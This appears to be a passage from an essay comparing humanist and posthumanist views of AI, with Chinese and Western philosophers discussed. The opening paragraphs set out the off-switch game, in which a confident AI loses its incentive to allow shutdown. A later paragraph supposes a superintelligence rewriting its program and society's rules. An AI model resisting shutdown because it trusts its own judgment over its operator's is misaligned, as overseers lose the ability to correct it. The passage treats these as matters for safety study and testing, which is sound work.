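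A safety researcher would ask whether a model trained on the code would accept shutdown when it mattered. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the incentive to accept shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot has a plan whose value to a person is *U*, which the person knows but the robot is unsure of. The robot can act at once, which is worth the expected value E[*U*], switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide. She will allow the plan if *U* is positive and stop it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

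Suppose the robot thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the plan will gain 6 and a one-third chance that it will lose 9. If it acts at once, the expected value is 4 − 3 = 1. If it waits, the person blocks the bad case and the expected value is 4, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone. But the advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain of *U*, and waiting can be worse if the person often makes mistakes. The researcher would therefore want to test Microsoft's models in the hard case, where a model is confident that its plan is good and that its operator is wrong.

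A posthumanist would ask who controls the off switch. In the off-switch game, *U* is the plan's value to one person. Suppose a town uses a Microsoft model to decide when to release water from a reservoir, and a certain release is worth 6 to the town and −9 to the farmers downstream. The operator, who works for the town, sees a gain and lets the model go ahead. The model has obeyed and a human was in control throughout, but nobody consulted the farmers or considered the fish. This fits a pattern familiar from Agamben, because the "human" in "human control" includes the operator but excludes other humans whom the decision affects.

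The safety researcher's question has to come first in practice, because an operator who cannot stop the model cannot stop it for the farmers' sake. But even a perfect answer to that question would not change the farmers' situation.

### Disagreements within China and the West

Žižek had raised a similar doubt about an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories, including Musk, called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether "we" should risk losing control of our civilization, and insisted that such decisions should not be left to unelected technology leaders. Žižek asked who was speaking for humanity. That is a fair question, since the "we" includes the head of several technology companies, but the answer does not affect whether the risk is real.

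Some Chinese philosophers are closer to the signatories than to Žižek. Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), best known for his theory of a world order based on the old Chinese idea of "all under heaven", takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. He argues that AI which remains a Turing machine, a device that follows a program step by step, lacks subjectivity and cannot reflect on itself. If it went beyond this and gained a will of its own, it could rewrite its program and the rules of society to suit its needs, putting human existence at risk. Liu Yongmou (刘永谋) also opposes superintelligence, but for a different reason. At a forum described in Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025), he called research on it a "dangerous fantasy" and asked for controllable, human-centric AI.

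Han, the Peking University humanist who also warns about superintelligence, is more hopeful than Zhao. He finds popular opinion contradictory, because people deny that human nature has to change and then despair about what AI may become. He thinks human nature is already changing, through culture and biology together, and sees this as a reason for optimism. Han is therefore a humanist who does not believe in a fixed human nature, so that part of Wu's critique does not apply to him.

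Chen sees a conflict between effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and supporters of "superalignment", who give priority to ensuring that systems much more intelligent than people act in line with human values. Chen hopes humanism can take people beyond both technological utopianism and prophecies of doom. Both schools of thought developed largely in California, so Chen, a Chinese humanist, is rejecting two American positions. Wu's dispute with humanism is as much among Chinese philosophers as between China and the West.

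### Humanism by way of the chatbot

Posthumanists also disagree among themselves about whether to welcome AI. In *Humanism strikes back*, Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) are sceptical of the enthusiasm with which posthumanist scholars seem to have embraced AI for its potential to unsettle humanist ideas. Their paper focuses on "self-development" and generative AI, which produces text or images.

Self-development is a good place to look for trouble. Someone who uses a chatbot as a tutor, coach and therapist may talk to a machine all day and still hold a very humanist view of herself. She is likely to think of herself as an individual with a potential to fulfil, and of the chatbot as a tool for fulfilling it. The technology that was supposed to dissolve the sovereign self would then be sold to her as a way to develop it.

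This is uncomfortable for Wu in particular, because he too recommends lifelong learning. He hopes that people and things will go on learning from one another, but lifelong learning could also mean that workers have to retrain every few years at their own expense, studying with a chatbot in the evenings to keep ahead of the machines.

Wu's best reply would begin with the parts of humanism that posthumanists accept. Herbrechter exempts its cultural, moral and scientific achievements, which he calls undeniable. A posthumanist in this sense need not welcome every case of a machine doing something that people thought only they could do. Wu could add that his objection to one-way discipline also covers the chatbot coach, since a company that decides how millions of people should improve themselves, and builds that decision into a model, is imposing one-way discipline on adults.

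The reply works only if Wu can tell a good exchange from a bad one. A conversation with a chatbot is two-way and already includes a non-human actor, so it nominally meets his conditions. To explain what is wrong with it, he would have to say how it affects the user and why that matters.
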